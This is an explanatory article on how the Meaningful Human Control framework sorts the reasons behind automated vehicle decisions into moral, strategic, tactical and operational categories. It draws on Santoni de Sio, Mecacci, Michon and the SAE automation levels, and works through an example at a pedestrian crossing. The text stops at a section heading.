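# Moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons: how the Meaningful Human Control framework sorts the reasons behind automated vehicle decisions

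## Human control over vehicles that drive themselves

Meaningful human control (MHC) is a philosophical account of when people remain in control of, and responsible for, a machine they do not direct from moment to moment. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Researchers, mostly at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have since applied it to automated vehicles. They sort the human reasons a vehicle should respond to into four categories: moral, strategic, tactical and operational.

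An automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing and slows down without anyone aboard touching the brake. If a person had been driving, their reasons would explain the slowing: someone was standing at the kerb, the law gives pedestrians priority, and the driver did not want to hurt anyone. When software is driving, the explanation is less obvious. The passenger may have been reading. The engineers had reasons for writing the braking software as they did, the legislators had reasons for the priority rule, and the pedestrian has an interest in the outcome. People might want a scheme for sorting these reasons because it is unclear whose reasons explain what the car did, and who would be responsible if it had not slowed.

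### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the people who make and operate learning machines can no longer predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with a "responsibility gap" that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as the claim that the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

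A legislature can always name someone to pay for the damage, since some forms of legal liability require little more than a causal link. Blame and criminal guilt normally also require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Assigning them to a person who had none of these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the political debate on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, where the campaign group Article 36 was using it by 2013. The principle was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for them. It attracted wide support, although nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant.

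### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply that theory. They started from the view, developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that people are responsible for an action when the decision-making process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The process does not respond to reasons when an agoraphobic recognises a strong reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but cannot do it. A brainwashed person's process may respond very well to reasons, but they are another person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then counted the machine as part of the process by which people act, so that they could apply the same two requirements to people and machine together.

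Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, which requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate the person from the outcome. The precise sense of "respond" draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had the facts been otherwise. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, illustrate tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes.

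Good results alone are therefore weak evidence that a system responds to the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, illustrates tracking with a car that slows at a pedestrian crossing. Suryana names the moral obligation to avoid harm and the intention to avoid a collision as reasons that the car's slowing should reflect. A car built to brake whenever it detects painted stripes would also slow at every crossing, but it would hit a person who stepped into the road ten metres before one, because its braking responds to the stripes rather than to those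 reasons.

Ownership became the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The term "tracing" comes from the theory of moral responsibility, where the standard example is a drunk driver. The driver is in no state to make responsible decisions at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to their earlier choice to drink, knowing that they would drive afterward. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choice to a system of many people and a machine, so responsibility for a crash may trace back beyond the driver to an inspector or a designer.

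Tracing requires that the same person both understand the technology and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap. The same gap could easily arise with a carmaker in the programmers' position and a trusting customer in the commanders'.

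A human's presence does not guarantee control, because a person whose job is to press a button when a light comes on has very little of it. People far from the machine, such as legislators, can also have a share of control without operating it. Meaningful human control does not necessarily make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is, on this account, in control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

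### Cars that need supervision and cars that need no driver

Who could satisfy the tracing condition depends on the kind of car. The usual classification is the *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. It lists six levels: no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5).

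The main divide here is between Levels 2 and 3. In partially automated driving, at Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must supervise throughout and be ready to take over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a driver-assistance system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in selected Californian cities in December 2026. It can handle a trip from start to destination, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver.

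From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. At Level 3, a person must still take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver in the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 caused so much confusion that clarifying it was the main change in the latest revision of the levels, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

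An account of control needs more than these levels. SAE International defines them by the role that the system's design assigns to the human, whatever the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running "still has the role of driver". That makes sense for an engineering standard, but tracing depends on what the person actually understands and can do, so an inattentive driver may fall well short of what tracing requires while still holding that role.

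Calvert describes Levels 4 and 5 as involving at most distant monitoring by humans. Under the 2018 theory, however, a vehicle with no one in the driver's seat may still be under meaningful human control through its designers and regulators.

### Why tracking needs a way to sort reasons

The tracking condition is usually stated as a requirement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledged that their definition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human, and that designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers are all candidates. For cars, they proposed that the vehicle should comply with every traffic rule the public authority has set and with some unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not with an individual driver's private reading of either. This already places some people's reasons above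 others'. They accepted that two people could agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later raised the same difficulty, asking how to define the relevant human in a given circumstance.

The condition that a vehicle respond to human reasons is too easy to meet if it doesn't specify whose reasons count. A car might take a crossing fast because its passenger is late for work and wants to hurry. The car has responded to a human reason, so its developer could claim that it meets the condition, even though it fails to respond to the reasons of the pedestrian or the lawmaker.

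Most real conflicts are less stark. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, give the example of a crossing with limited visibility, where slowing down protects a pedestrian who might be there, but keeping speed helps the traffic behind. Human drivers decide case by case, from experience and instinct, whereas whoever programs an automated vehicle has to decide in advance for every vehicle that runs the software.

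Another difficulty is that the reasons behind a driving decision relate to each other in different ways. "Avoid harming people", "arrive by nine" and "brake now" can all apply at the same moment. Braking is a means of fulfilling the duty to avoid harm, whereas arriving by nine may conflict with that duty. A designer working from a single unsorted list of reasons would have trouble telling these two relations apart.

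The Meaningful Human Control framework sorts the reasons behind automated vehicle decisions into four categories. Moral reasons are ethical principles and social or legal norms, such as fairness, avoiding harm or obeying traffic law; later versions of the scheme call them normative reasons. Strategic reasons are goals and plans for a trip or a longer period, such as the destination or the arrival time. Tactical reasons concern short-term manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking, merging or yielding. Operational reasons concern moment-to-moment steering and braking.

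At the crossing, the duty not to hurt the pedestrian is a moral reason, the passenger's wish to be on time is strategic, letting the pedestrian go first is tactical, and pressing the brake is operational. Sorting the reasons this way lets a designer check a car against them and helps connect each reason to the people who typically hold it, but it does not determine which reason takes priority.

The scheme also widens the original theory. In 2018 the tracking condition covered moral reasons, and an intention to turn right at the next junction is not ordinarily a moral reason. Because the scheme also counts strategic, tactical and operational reasons, a car can fail the tracking condition by ignoring its passenger's travel plans, even if it does nothing morally wrong.

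### Who developed the scheme

The 2018 theory dealt mainly with weapons and discussed automated driving only briefly, near the end, as an illustration. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examined vehicles in detail in 2020. Suryana credits them with distinguishing the four levels of reasons, which they adapted from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 model of what drivers do. They also arranged reasons on a proximity scale by how closely each influences the system's behaviour.

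Suryana and colleagues then used the four categories to classify the reasons that 18 experts on automated vehicles gave in interviews, and posted the study in July 2025. A revised version is a chapter of Suryana's dissertation, defended at Delft on 10 June 2026. The dissertation also covers computer models of vehicle decisions, the experiences of people who drive partially automated cars, and a driving-simulator experiment. One of the propositions accompanying it is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

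The people who built the scheme and those who have tested it are largely the same people or close colleagues, so agreement among their studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Calvert co-wrote the expert study and supervised the dissertation. Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote both the 2018 theory and its 2020 application, sat on the doctoral committee.

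## From three levels of driving to a scale of reasons

Three of the four categories come from traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided the driver's task into three levels, refining a model he had first presented in 1971. At the strategic level, drivers plan the trip, including the destination, route and arrival time. At the tactical level, they deal with the road and the other people on it by overtaking, turning or keeping their distance. At the operational level, they work the steering wheel and pedals. In Michon's model, strategic plans span a long time, tactical manoeuvres take seconds and operational control takes milliseconds.

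The levels form a hierarchy. Schaap (2012), in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*, gives the example of a city junction, where the route determines the lane and the turn, and the turn determines the steering angle and the pressure on the accelerator. Lower levels can also affect higher ones. A driver who finds the left turn blocked has to choose another route, and a driver whose car starts to slide on a slippery road ignores the route until the car is back under control.

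Many researchers adopted Michon's model, mostly as a description of driving. Schaap found that few had tested it against what drivers do on the road, and that it did not yet cover drivers' motivations or thinking. This gap is a problem for anyone sorting reasons, because the model's levels describe what drivers do without explaining why.

Michon wanted a model in which control could switch between levels at the right moment. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, object that this puts control on one level at a time, whereas a driver can hold the lane, overtake a lorry and keep an eye on the arrival time simultaneously. In their model, four control loops run at once. Each correction to keep the car in its lane takes less than a second, and adjusting speed and position among other vehicles takes between a second and a minute. Monitoring the car and the traffic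 can last the whole trip. Choosing the goal takes only minutes, mostly before departure, but affects the rest of the trip. The time a decision takes can therefore differ greatly from the time over which it matters, so "time span" separates the levels less precisely than it seems to.

### The same three words in the SAE standard

Engineers use Michon's vocabulary too. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard that defines the six levels of driving automation, credits him with the terms "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" and defines them similarly. Tactical effort also includes choosing a speed and checking the mirrors, and operational effort consists of "split-second reactions that can be considered pre-cognitive or innate", such as tiny steering corrections or braking for a sudden obstacle.

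The standard uses these terms to define its central concept, the "dynamic driving task", which covers the operational and tactical functions needed to drive in traffic but not the strategic ones. Up to Level 2, the system does mainly operational work, and from Level 3 upwards it also does the tactical work. The user makes the strategic decisions, although SAE International accepts that some driverless vehicles may choose their own timing, route or even destination in line with purposes set by a user or a dispatching company. The newer edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly with the international standards body ISO, keeps the same division.

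These definitions are hard to apply to reasons, and the standard itself warns that the terms may mean something else in other contexts. The standard classifies functions, regardless of who or what performs them, so the fact that a Level 4 car performs tactical functions doesn't mean it has tactical reasons. The definition of operational effort fits reasons even less well. If a steering correction is pre-cognitive, the driver may have no particular reason in mind, whereas an operational reason in the Meaningful Human Control framework is something like an intention to brake.

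The standard also has no level for law or ethics. It is meant to be descriptive rather than normative, so a car can perform the whole dynamic driving task and still drive badly or unlawfully. The standard is therefore not enough to judge whether the car responds to the right people's reasons.

### Two complaints about control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio began their 2020 argument by deriving a notion of control from Michon's model. On this notion, an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They admitted that it is unclear how far Michon's three levels correspond to control in general. Their criticisms therefore apply to this derived notion, which Michon may never have held.

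Their first complaint was that the notion asks too little of people. Suppose a passenger enters an address and falls asleep, and the car runs two red lights on the way there. The car has responded to the passenger's strategic plan, so the passenger counts as having at least strategic control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe such people as holding "very loose reins", because processes they neither understand nor control carry out their plans. Calling this control could make an unsafe arrangement look acceptable.

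They also object that the notion treats people and software alike. Driving software has operational control of a car as long as the car does what the software commands, just as a driver has it when turning the wheel. This is convenient for engineers, who can describe a partially automated car as one whose software handles the lower levels while the driver keeps the strategic one. But only people can bear moral and legal responsibility, so a car could count as fully under control when nobody can answer for what it does.

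The complaint about software seems the stronger of the two. Meaningful human control also gives some control to people who have little contact with the car, since a legislator who votes for a speed limit has even less than the sleeping passenger. The two accounts differ in what else they require. Under meaningful human control, the car must respond to the other relevant reasons as well as the passenger's plan, and the car that ran the red lights did not. The worry that nobody understands the process falls under the tracing condition, and no way of sorting reasons could settle it.

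### Reasons at different distances from an action

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the philosophy of action, which studies how people's reasons relate to what they do, to identify which reasons a car might respond to. They started from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes three kinds of intention. A person may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. Intentions can coincide with an action, accompany it or come well before it.

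Anscombe also held that we need the concept of intention mainly to make sense of what people do. A physiologist may better explain what caused an arm to move, but only the intention to steal explains why the person entered the flat. On this view, philosophers of action should classify reasons by how they relate to each other and to the behaviour they explain. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted to do something close to this for cars.

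Michael Bratman added plans, and Alfred Mele summarised his work using the terms "proximal intention", which concerns what to do now, and "distal intention", which concerns what to do later. Distal intentions are usually parts of larger plans. Someone who intends to drive to the coast on Saturday will tend to stick to that intention, work out how to get there, and avoid making conflicting plans. The intention also helps other people coordinate with the driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio matched distal intentions with Michon's strategic tasks and proximal intentions with his operational tasks.

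These are all one person's intentions, but Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that rules and norms can be reasons too, because they coordinate and structure people's intentions much as plans do. A driver who accepts the rule of stopping at red lights doesn't have to decide at each one whether to stop.

Finally, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the "accordion effect", a phrase Donald Davidson took from Joel Feinberg. It originally meant that we can stretch the description of an action to include more of its consequences. For example, we can say that a man moved his finger, flipped a switch, lit the room or alerted a burglar. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stretched the explanation of an action in the other direction, to include more of the reasons behind it.

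Their example is a car steering right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway, but may also intend to get home in order to go to bed early, be rested the next day and so do well at work. Each of these reasons explains the same movement, and an observer who cites one need not deny the others.

A scale of reasons handles simultaneous levels better than a model in which control switches between them, because the driver still wants to get home while turning the steering wheel. It also changes what we can assess with the tracking condition. If several reasons are behind one movement, a car may respond to the intention to steer right but not to the intention to get home safely.

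Reasons are harder to assign in an automated vehicle than the example of a human driver suggests. A driver who steers right has all the reasons for doing so, from turning the wheel to pursuing a career. In an automated car, the passenger wants to get home, engineers decided how the software should choose an exit, and perhaps nobody intends this particular turn of the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not find this unusual, because people on a train or bus also plan to arrive at a certain place and time without any intention about speed or braking, and usually could not act on one if they had it. Unlike a driverless car, though, a bus has a driver who does have those intentions.

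### What proximity measures

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered the reasons on their scale by proximity, which depends on time and complexity. A proximal reason is typically closer in time to the behaviour than a distal one, and it is also simpler. The intention to brake usually cannot be broken down into smaller intentions, whereas the plan to drive home can be broken down into taking a certain road, slowing at the crossroads, steering right and accelerating again. More complex reasons affect the car only through simpler ones like these.

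Time needs careful handling when a machine carries out the action. A driver's intention to brake comes just before the braking or coincides with it, but a machine can introduce a delay of any length. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagined an operator on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. The vehicle responds perfectly to the operator's intention, but about 14 minutes late. That intention precedes the behaviour by more time than many of a motorist's plans do.

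They answer that only relative distance matters. Suppose the operator planned the day's route three hours before sending the command and decided to avoid the crater one second before sending it. The delay puts both the plan and the decision 14 minutes further from the turn, so the decision to avoid the crater is still the more proximal reason.

That works because the delay is uniform, but in a car it often isn't. An engineer may have decided years ago how hard the car should brake when something blocks its path, while the passenger chose the destination this morning. The engineer's decision is more distal than the passenger's travel plan if judged by time alone, but more proximal if judged by complexity. Complexity would have to take priority over time for the scale to match Michon's levels.

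Proximity and complexity can also conflict within one person. A passenger who feels chest pain may decide to abandon the trip and go to the nearest hospital, and the car may turn seconds later. The decision is close to the turn in time, but it is a complex plan with many steps. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio gave no unit for proximity and no rule for weighing time against complexity, so this reason has no clear place on the scale. The scale is more useful for ordering reasons that form a chain, such as steering right in order to leave the motorway in order to get home, than for comparing unrelated reasons.

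### How many classes the scale needs

The scale is continuous. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regarded Michon's three levels and Bratman's two kinds of intention as different ways of dividing the same space, with the number of divisions depending on what each author wanted to explain. They considered classes of reasons useful but unnecessary, and people may draw more or fewer of them to suit the context. Classes make it easier to compare the scale with the theories it came from and to connect reasons with the groups of people who typically hold them.

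The number of levels varies between models of driving. *Analyse van de rijtaak*, a Dutch analysis of the driving task, has four because it separates the choice of destination and means of transport from the choice of route, whereas Michon put both at the strategic level. Tanida and Pöppel instead divide the middle of the range, separating the sequence of milestones on the way to a goal from manoeuvres such as overtaking. Both divisions are valid. An engineer designing a navigation system may care about the distinction between destination and route, which would make little difference to someone designing brakes.

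Later work on meaningful human control also varies in how many classes of reasons it uses. In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for carmakers, road authorities and regulators, Calvert, Johnsen and George divide the scale into three classes, with values and norms at the distal end, plans in the middle and intentions at the proximal end. Their diagram has no separate places for tactical and operational reasons.

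The four categories are a convenient way to divide the scale, but the philosophy behind it doesn't require exactly four. Two people who put the same reason in neighbouring categories may just have drawn the line in different places. Disagreement about the order of reasons would be more serious, because the scale is meant to capture that order. They would disagree in this way if one of them placed the wish to get home closer to the car's behaviour than the intention to steer right.

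### Where the fourth category comes from

The highest level in Michon's model is the driver's plan for the trip. The model describes one person's task, so it leaves out reasons that belong to a legislature or to society as a whole. The tracking condition covers the reasons of everyone relevant, so the scale has to include them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio adopted Raz's view of norms, which let them extend the scale past the driver's plans to the rules and values that constrain those plans. Adding these norms to Michon's three levels makes four categories.

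Including norms in the scale means considering more people's reasons. Drivers and passengers typically hold the more proximal reasons, while a government expresses its reasons through laws that limit what drivers may plan. A car can also respond to human reasons by responding to a traffic light, because the people who installed the light and wrote the rules for it had reasons for doing so.

Calvert and colleagues give an example of how a distal reason can affect a car's behaviour. If a model's sensors work poorly in dim light, a crash is more likely at dusk. The manufacturer can act on the reason "do not harm people" by restricting the automated system to daylight, and legislators can support this by banning the system's use in other conditions. People who value human life have then turned that value into a restriction, which the car can follow without representing the value itself.

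The fourth category, however, is more than the far end of the scale. The driver who steers right wants to do well at work, which is a more distal reason than getting home but not a moral norm. The rule against driving through a red light is a norm, yet it is simple and applies at the moment the car reaches the junction. Norms seem to be distal more because they are general and influence other reasons than because of any gap in time. They also come from a different source, since they can bind a driver who has no wish to follow them.

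A reason's distance on the scale does not show how much it matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrated one way to use the scale, a two-rule algorithm that lets distal reasons override proximal ones, but they acknowledged that other policies could favour the driver's freedom.

### Why more automation can mean more control

On the scale of reasons, a driver does not necessarily have less control when the car does more by itself, because the scale also counts the driver's more distal reasons. The driver does have less control on Michon's operational level.

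A partially automated car whose driver can take over at any time slows when the driver brakes and turns when the driver turns the wheel. If only proximal reasons counted, this car would largely satisfy the tracking condition. So would a vintage car with no automation, which is why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this test was too weak for an automated car.

The driver also intends to arrive safely. Suppose the driver switches on the automated system, stops paying attention and does not react to warnings. A car that carries on is responding to the driver's decision to hand over the steering, but it may fail to respond to the intention to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio saw this conflict in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. A more capable car could detect that the driver was not reacting, slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane. It would do more without the driver's involvement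 and serve the driver's reasons better. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can mean more meaningful human control, provided that it makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons.

In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) apply the theory to city streets, where automated cars share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. They argue that people can stay in control while drivers do less of the operational work. They also consider a proposal to make automated cars more predictable by having them imitate human drivers. If most people speed on a certain road, a car that learned from them would speed there too. In effect, its designers would have overruled a limit that legislators had approved. Such a car could be highly automated and closely match what drivers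 do, yet fail to respond to the legal norm.

Mecacci and colleagues also cite research showing that people become inattentive when a task demands too little of them, and that taking back manual control can suddenly demand too much. A driver who only supervises may therefore have the formal authority to intervene but not be able to do so in time. Reducing the driver's role could then increase control, if the car, the road and the rules took over the tasks the driver was failing to do.

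Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to the whole system of people, vehicles, roads and institutions, so the vehicle itself need not understand everything. People in the system can recognise some of the reasons, and designers can build suitable responses into the technology in advance. This was their reply to the objection that a car would have to understand people's reasons before it could respond to them, which would take more intelligence than cars are likely to have soon.

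The reply works well for problems that someone has foreseen. For example, a car can follow a daylight restriction by using a light sensor, without any grasp of ethics. The reply works less well when nobody anticipated the situation and the car has to act before a person can interpret what is happening. With fewer people on the road to recognise reasons as they arise, more depends on what the designers thought of beforehand.

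## The four categories and the criteria that define them

Suryana and colleagues analysed their expert interviews using four fixed categories, which make answers easier to sort than a continuous scale with no boundaries. Their 2025 preprint distinguishes the categories by four criteria: level of abstraction, timing, complexity and the role of the decision-maker.

A reason is abstract if it leaves out particular circumstances. "Treat people fairly" is more abstract than "brake before this crossing", which applies at one place and moment. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, similarly place specific and personal reasons at the near end of the proximity scale and generic and implicit ones at the far end. They give the desire not to injure other people as a general reason, and manoeuvring the vehicle to avoid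 discomfort as a more specific one.

Timing concerns how long a reason lasts or how soon an action follows from it. Complexity concerns whether people can break a reason down into simpler ones. This definition of complexity comes from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's 2020 paper, and the preprint names the criterion without explaining it.

In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues describe the fourth criterion, the human agent, first as the role of the decision-maker, then as the type of agent typically responsible for a decision, and later as the person to whom they attribute the reason. These can be three different people. A pedestrian who wants to cross has a reason that the car should respond to, but does not decide what the car does and is not responsible for its braking. The last meaning fits the tracking condition best, because that condition concerns whose reasons the car responds to.

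### The four definitions

Suryana and colleagues describe moral reasons (ethical principles and social or legal norms) as abstract, long-term, and typically coming from institutions or wider social expectations. A car responds to a moral reason when it follows a shared rule by waiting at a red light on an empty road, where nobody is at risk. It responds to another when it gives pedestrians the same consideration as its occupants, regardless of how rich or poor any of them are.

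For moral reasons, "long-term in scope" seems to refer to how long the reason stays valid. The rule about red lights has been in force for generations, even though it affects a given car for perhaps a minute. For operational reasons, timing means how quickly the action follows. The coders also looked at whether a reason concerned planning, real-time action or reflection, which is a third sense of timing.

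Strategic reasons are broader planning goals, such as a better route or a shorter journey. They are moderately abstract, last longer than a single manoeuvre, and usually belong to the driver as planner. A passenger who picks the motorway to save ten minutes has a strategic reason. Suryana also counts risk tolerance as strategic, which would cover a passenger who prefers arriving late to having the car overtake on a country road.

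Two reasons can meet all the criteria for a strategic reason equally well and still deserve different treatment. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, compare drivers rushing to an emergency room with drivers rushing to work. Both want to arrive quickly, but a society might allow the first group more freedom on the road. That difference depends on a moral judgement about the goals, which classifying both as strategic leaves out.

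Tactical reasons concern short-term decisions during the drive, such as merging or overtaking. They are more concrete than strategic reasons and depend on the immediate traffic. Calvert and Mecacci give the example of a driver who plans a lane change to reach an off-ramp. Another example is wanting to wait for a larger gap before turning across oncoming traffic.

The preprint also defines tactical reasons more briefly, as those involving interactions with other road users. That would exclude the lane change if the motorway were empty. The longer definition is more useful, because a lane change is the same kind of manoeuvre whether or not anyone else is there.

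Operational reasons concern real-time control. They are highly specific and respond to cues that change from moment to moment. Examples include braking to keep a safe distance from the car in front and steering to stay in the middle of the lane. According to the preprint, either the automated system or a human driver implements them.

### The criteria side by side

The table combines the preprint's definitions with the 2020 account of complexity. Neither source gives a degree of complexity for each of the four categories, so the complexity column is an inference.

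| Category | Abstraction | Timing | Complexity | Human agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Abstract | Long-term | Unclear: norms limit plans but need not contain simpler reasons | Institutions and society |
| Strategic | Moderately abstract | A trip or longer | High: a plan contains many simpler intentions | The driver as planner |
| Tactical | More concrete | Short-term, during the drive | Medium: a manoeuvre contains several control actions | Not named in the definition |
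| Operational | Highly specific | Moment to moment | Low: usually nothing simpler to break it into | The driver, or unclear if software is driving |

The complexity column works well for the three categories that come from Michon, where each reason contains the simpler ones below it.

Moral reasons fit this pattern less neatly. "Do not injure anyone" rules out some plans and changes others, but it is not itself a plan that a driver completes in a series of steps. A car still has to brake, steer or take some other specific action to avoid injuring people, but this shows that moral reasons are far from the car's behaviour, not that they are complex.

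Complexity may have had little influence on the actual sorting. In describing how they evaluated each reason, Suryana and colleagues listed its timing, level of abstraction and human agent, but not its complexity. This omission probably matters little for trips, where the more complex reasons are also more abstract. For norms, it leaves open whether complexity should count at all.

Two cells in the agent column are weak. The cell for tactical reasons is empty because the definition doesn't specify an agent. Later in the preprint, Suryana and colleagues link tactical and operational reasons to people close to the vehicle, such as its occupants and other road users, and note that designers appear at every level. An analyst can draw some candidates for the empty cell from this, but can't determine from it which of them has the tactical reason when, for example, a car merges in front of a lorry.

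The person listed in the operational cell is only the one who carries out the action. An automated system can carry out a decision to brake, but under this theory the reason that explains the braking must be a human's. If no one is driving, the best candidate is usually the designer who decided how the car should brake. The experts' answers support this choice, since all their expectations about operational behaviour involved the designer, sometimes together with the occupant.

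### A late passenger at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose an automated car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h. Its only passenger is running late for a nine o'clock meeting. Forty metres ahead, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing where pedestrians have legal priority. If the car brakes gently, at three metres per second squared, it will stop in about 32 metres and just under five seconds. Waiting for the pedestrian and getting back up to speed might delay the passenger by 15 seconds.

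The moral reasons are to avoid harming the pedestrian and to obey the priority rule. Both are abstract, because neither is specific to this car or this pedestrian, and both applied before the trip began. The priority rule comes from the legislature. The duty to avoid harm has no single source, although the pedestrian has the most obvious interest in it.

The strategic reason is to arrive by nine. It is less abstract because it specifies a place and a time, but it doesn't specify how fast the car should go at any point. It applies until the passenger arrives, and it includes simpler reasons for choosing certain roads, lanes and turns. The preprint attributes strategic reasons to the driver, but in this car the passenger does the planning instead.

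Yielding is the tactical reason. It concerns this pedestrian at this crossing and lasts a few seconds. It also contains simpler reasons to slow down, stop, wait and set off again. It is harder to say whose reason it is. The passenger may be reading emails and have no view about the crossing. The pedestrian wants the car to yield, and a designer decided that it should in situations like this.

The operational reason is to brake now. It cannot be broken down further, and the car has to act on it almost immediately. A human driver would have this reason while pressing the pedal. In the automated car, the closest equivalent may be a designer's decision, made long before, about when and how hard to brake.

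Three of these four reasons form a chain, in which avoiding harm explains why the car yields and yielding explains why it brakes. The fourth, the late passenger's need to arrive by nine, supports a different tactical reason, to go first, and a different operational reason, to keep up speed. The tactical and operational categories therefore each contain a reason to stop and a reason to continue. A developer who recorded only that the car had responded to one tactical and one operational reason would not know whether it had stopped.

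### Law, ethics and custom in one category

The moral category combines what the law requires, what is right, and what people on the road expect. These can differ, and the shorter definitions tend to leave out at least one. The preprint's explanation of its interview questions mentions ethical principles and social norms but not the law, which appears in the fuller definition. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), a study of Tesla drivers, gives respect for regulations as its only example of a moral reason. The first chapter of Suryana's dissertation describes the category in terms of moral values such as protecting human life, and the second adds legal rules and social expectations.

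It makes sense to keep the three together because each can give drivers a reason to do something they would rather not do, which distinguishes them from the drivers' own plans. They are also connected. Calvert and Mecacci place regulations at the distal end of the scale, along with the "softer moral values and norms" from which regulations normally stem. A low speed limit outside a school exists because people want to protect children, so a car that keeps to the limit also responds to that value.

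Driving on the right is not morally better than driving on the left, but once a country has chosen a side, drivers have a strong moral reason to keep to it. Even an arbitrary traffic rule can therefore fit fairly easily into the same category as an ethical principle.

Problems arise when the three conflict. One expert Suryana interviewed compared cyclists in the Netherlands and California. The expert argued that if Dutch cyclists followed only the principle of avoiding harm, they would stop whenever a pedestrian might cross their path, but they usually keep going unless the pedestrian clearly steps into the road. People in California might consider this improper or even immoral. An automated car that learned when to yield in one place could therefore behave badly by the standards of the other, even if people in both cared equally about avoiding harm.

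Another expert thought that an automated car should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore the rules, but that it might be safer adapting to the surrounding traffic when that traffic is moving at a different speed from the posted limit. The expert therefore put law above custom in the first case and safety above law in the second, and all three are moral reasons in the scheme's broad sense of "moral".

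Saying that a car responds to moral reasons is therefore not very informative. The statement could describe a car that follows the traffic code and ignores every unwritten expectation, or one that exceeds the speed limit to match the cars around it. A regulator would need to know which norms the car responds to and what happens when they conflict.

The differences also affect how problems can be fixed. A legislature can change a bad traffic law, and engineers can then update the software. Nobody has the same authority over a custom, and no institution can settle an ethical disagreement by vote. In the journal version of the expert study, Suryana and colleagues restore some of these distinctions by treating rule compliance, social appropriateness and fairness as separate kinds of reason within the larger scheme.

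It can also be unclear whose reasons these are. A law has identifiable authors and a custom belongs to a community, but an ethical reason may belong to no one in particular. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops this into an objection to the tracking condition. On some consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, anything that makes the world better is a reason for anyone to act. If a car responds to such a reason, tracking cannot establish whose reason it was, so it cannot help to decide who is responsible.

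The objection is much stronger for ethical principles than for laws. Defenders of the framework could reply that responsibility depends on the tracing condition. That is a reasonable answer about responsibility, but it does not identify which agent ethical reasons belong to, because attributing a reason to "society" may amount to attributing it to everyone.

### How the definitions changed

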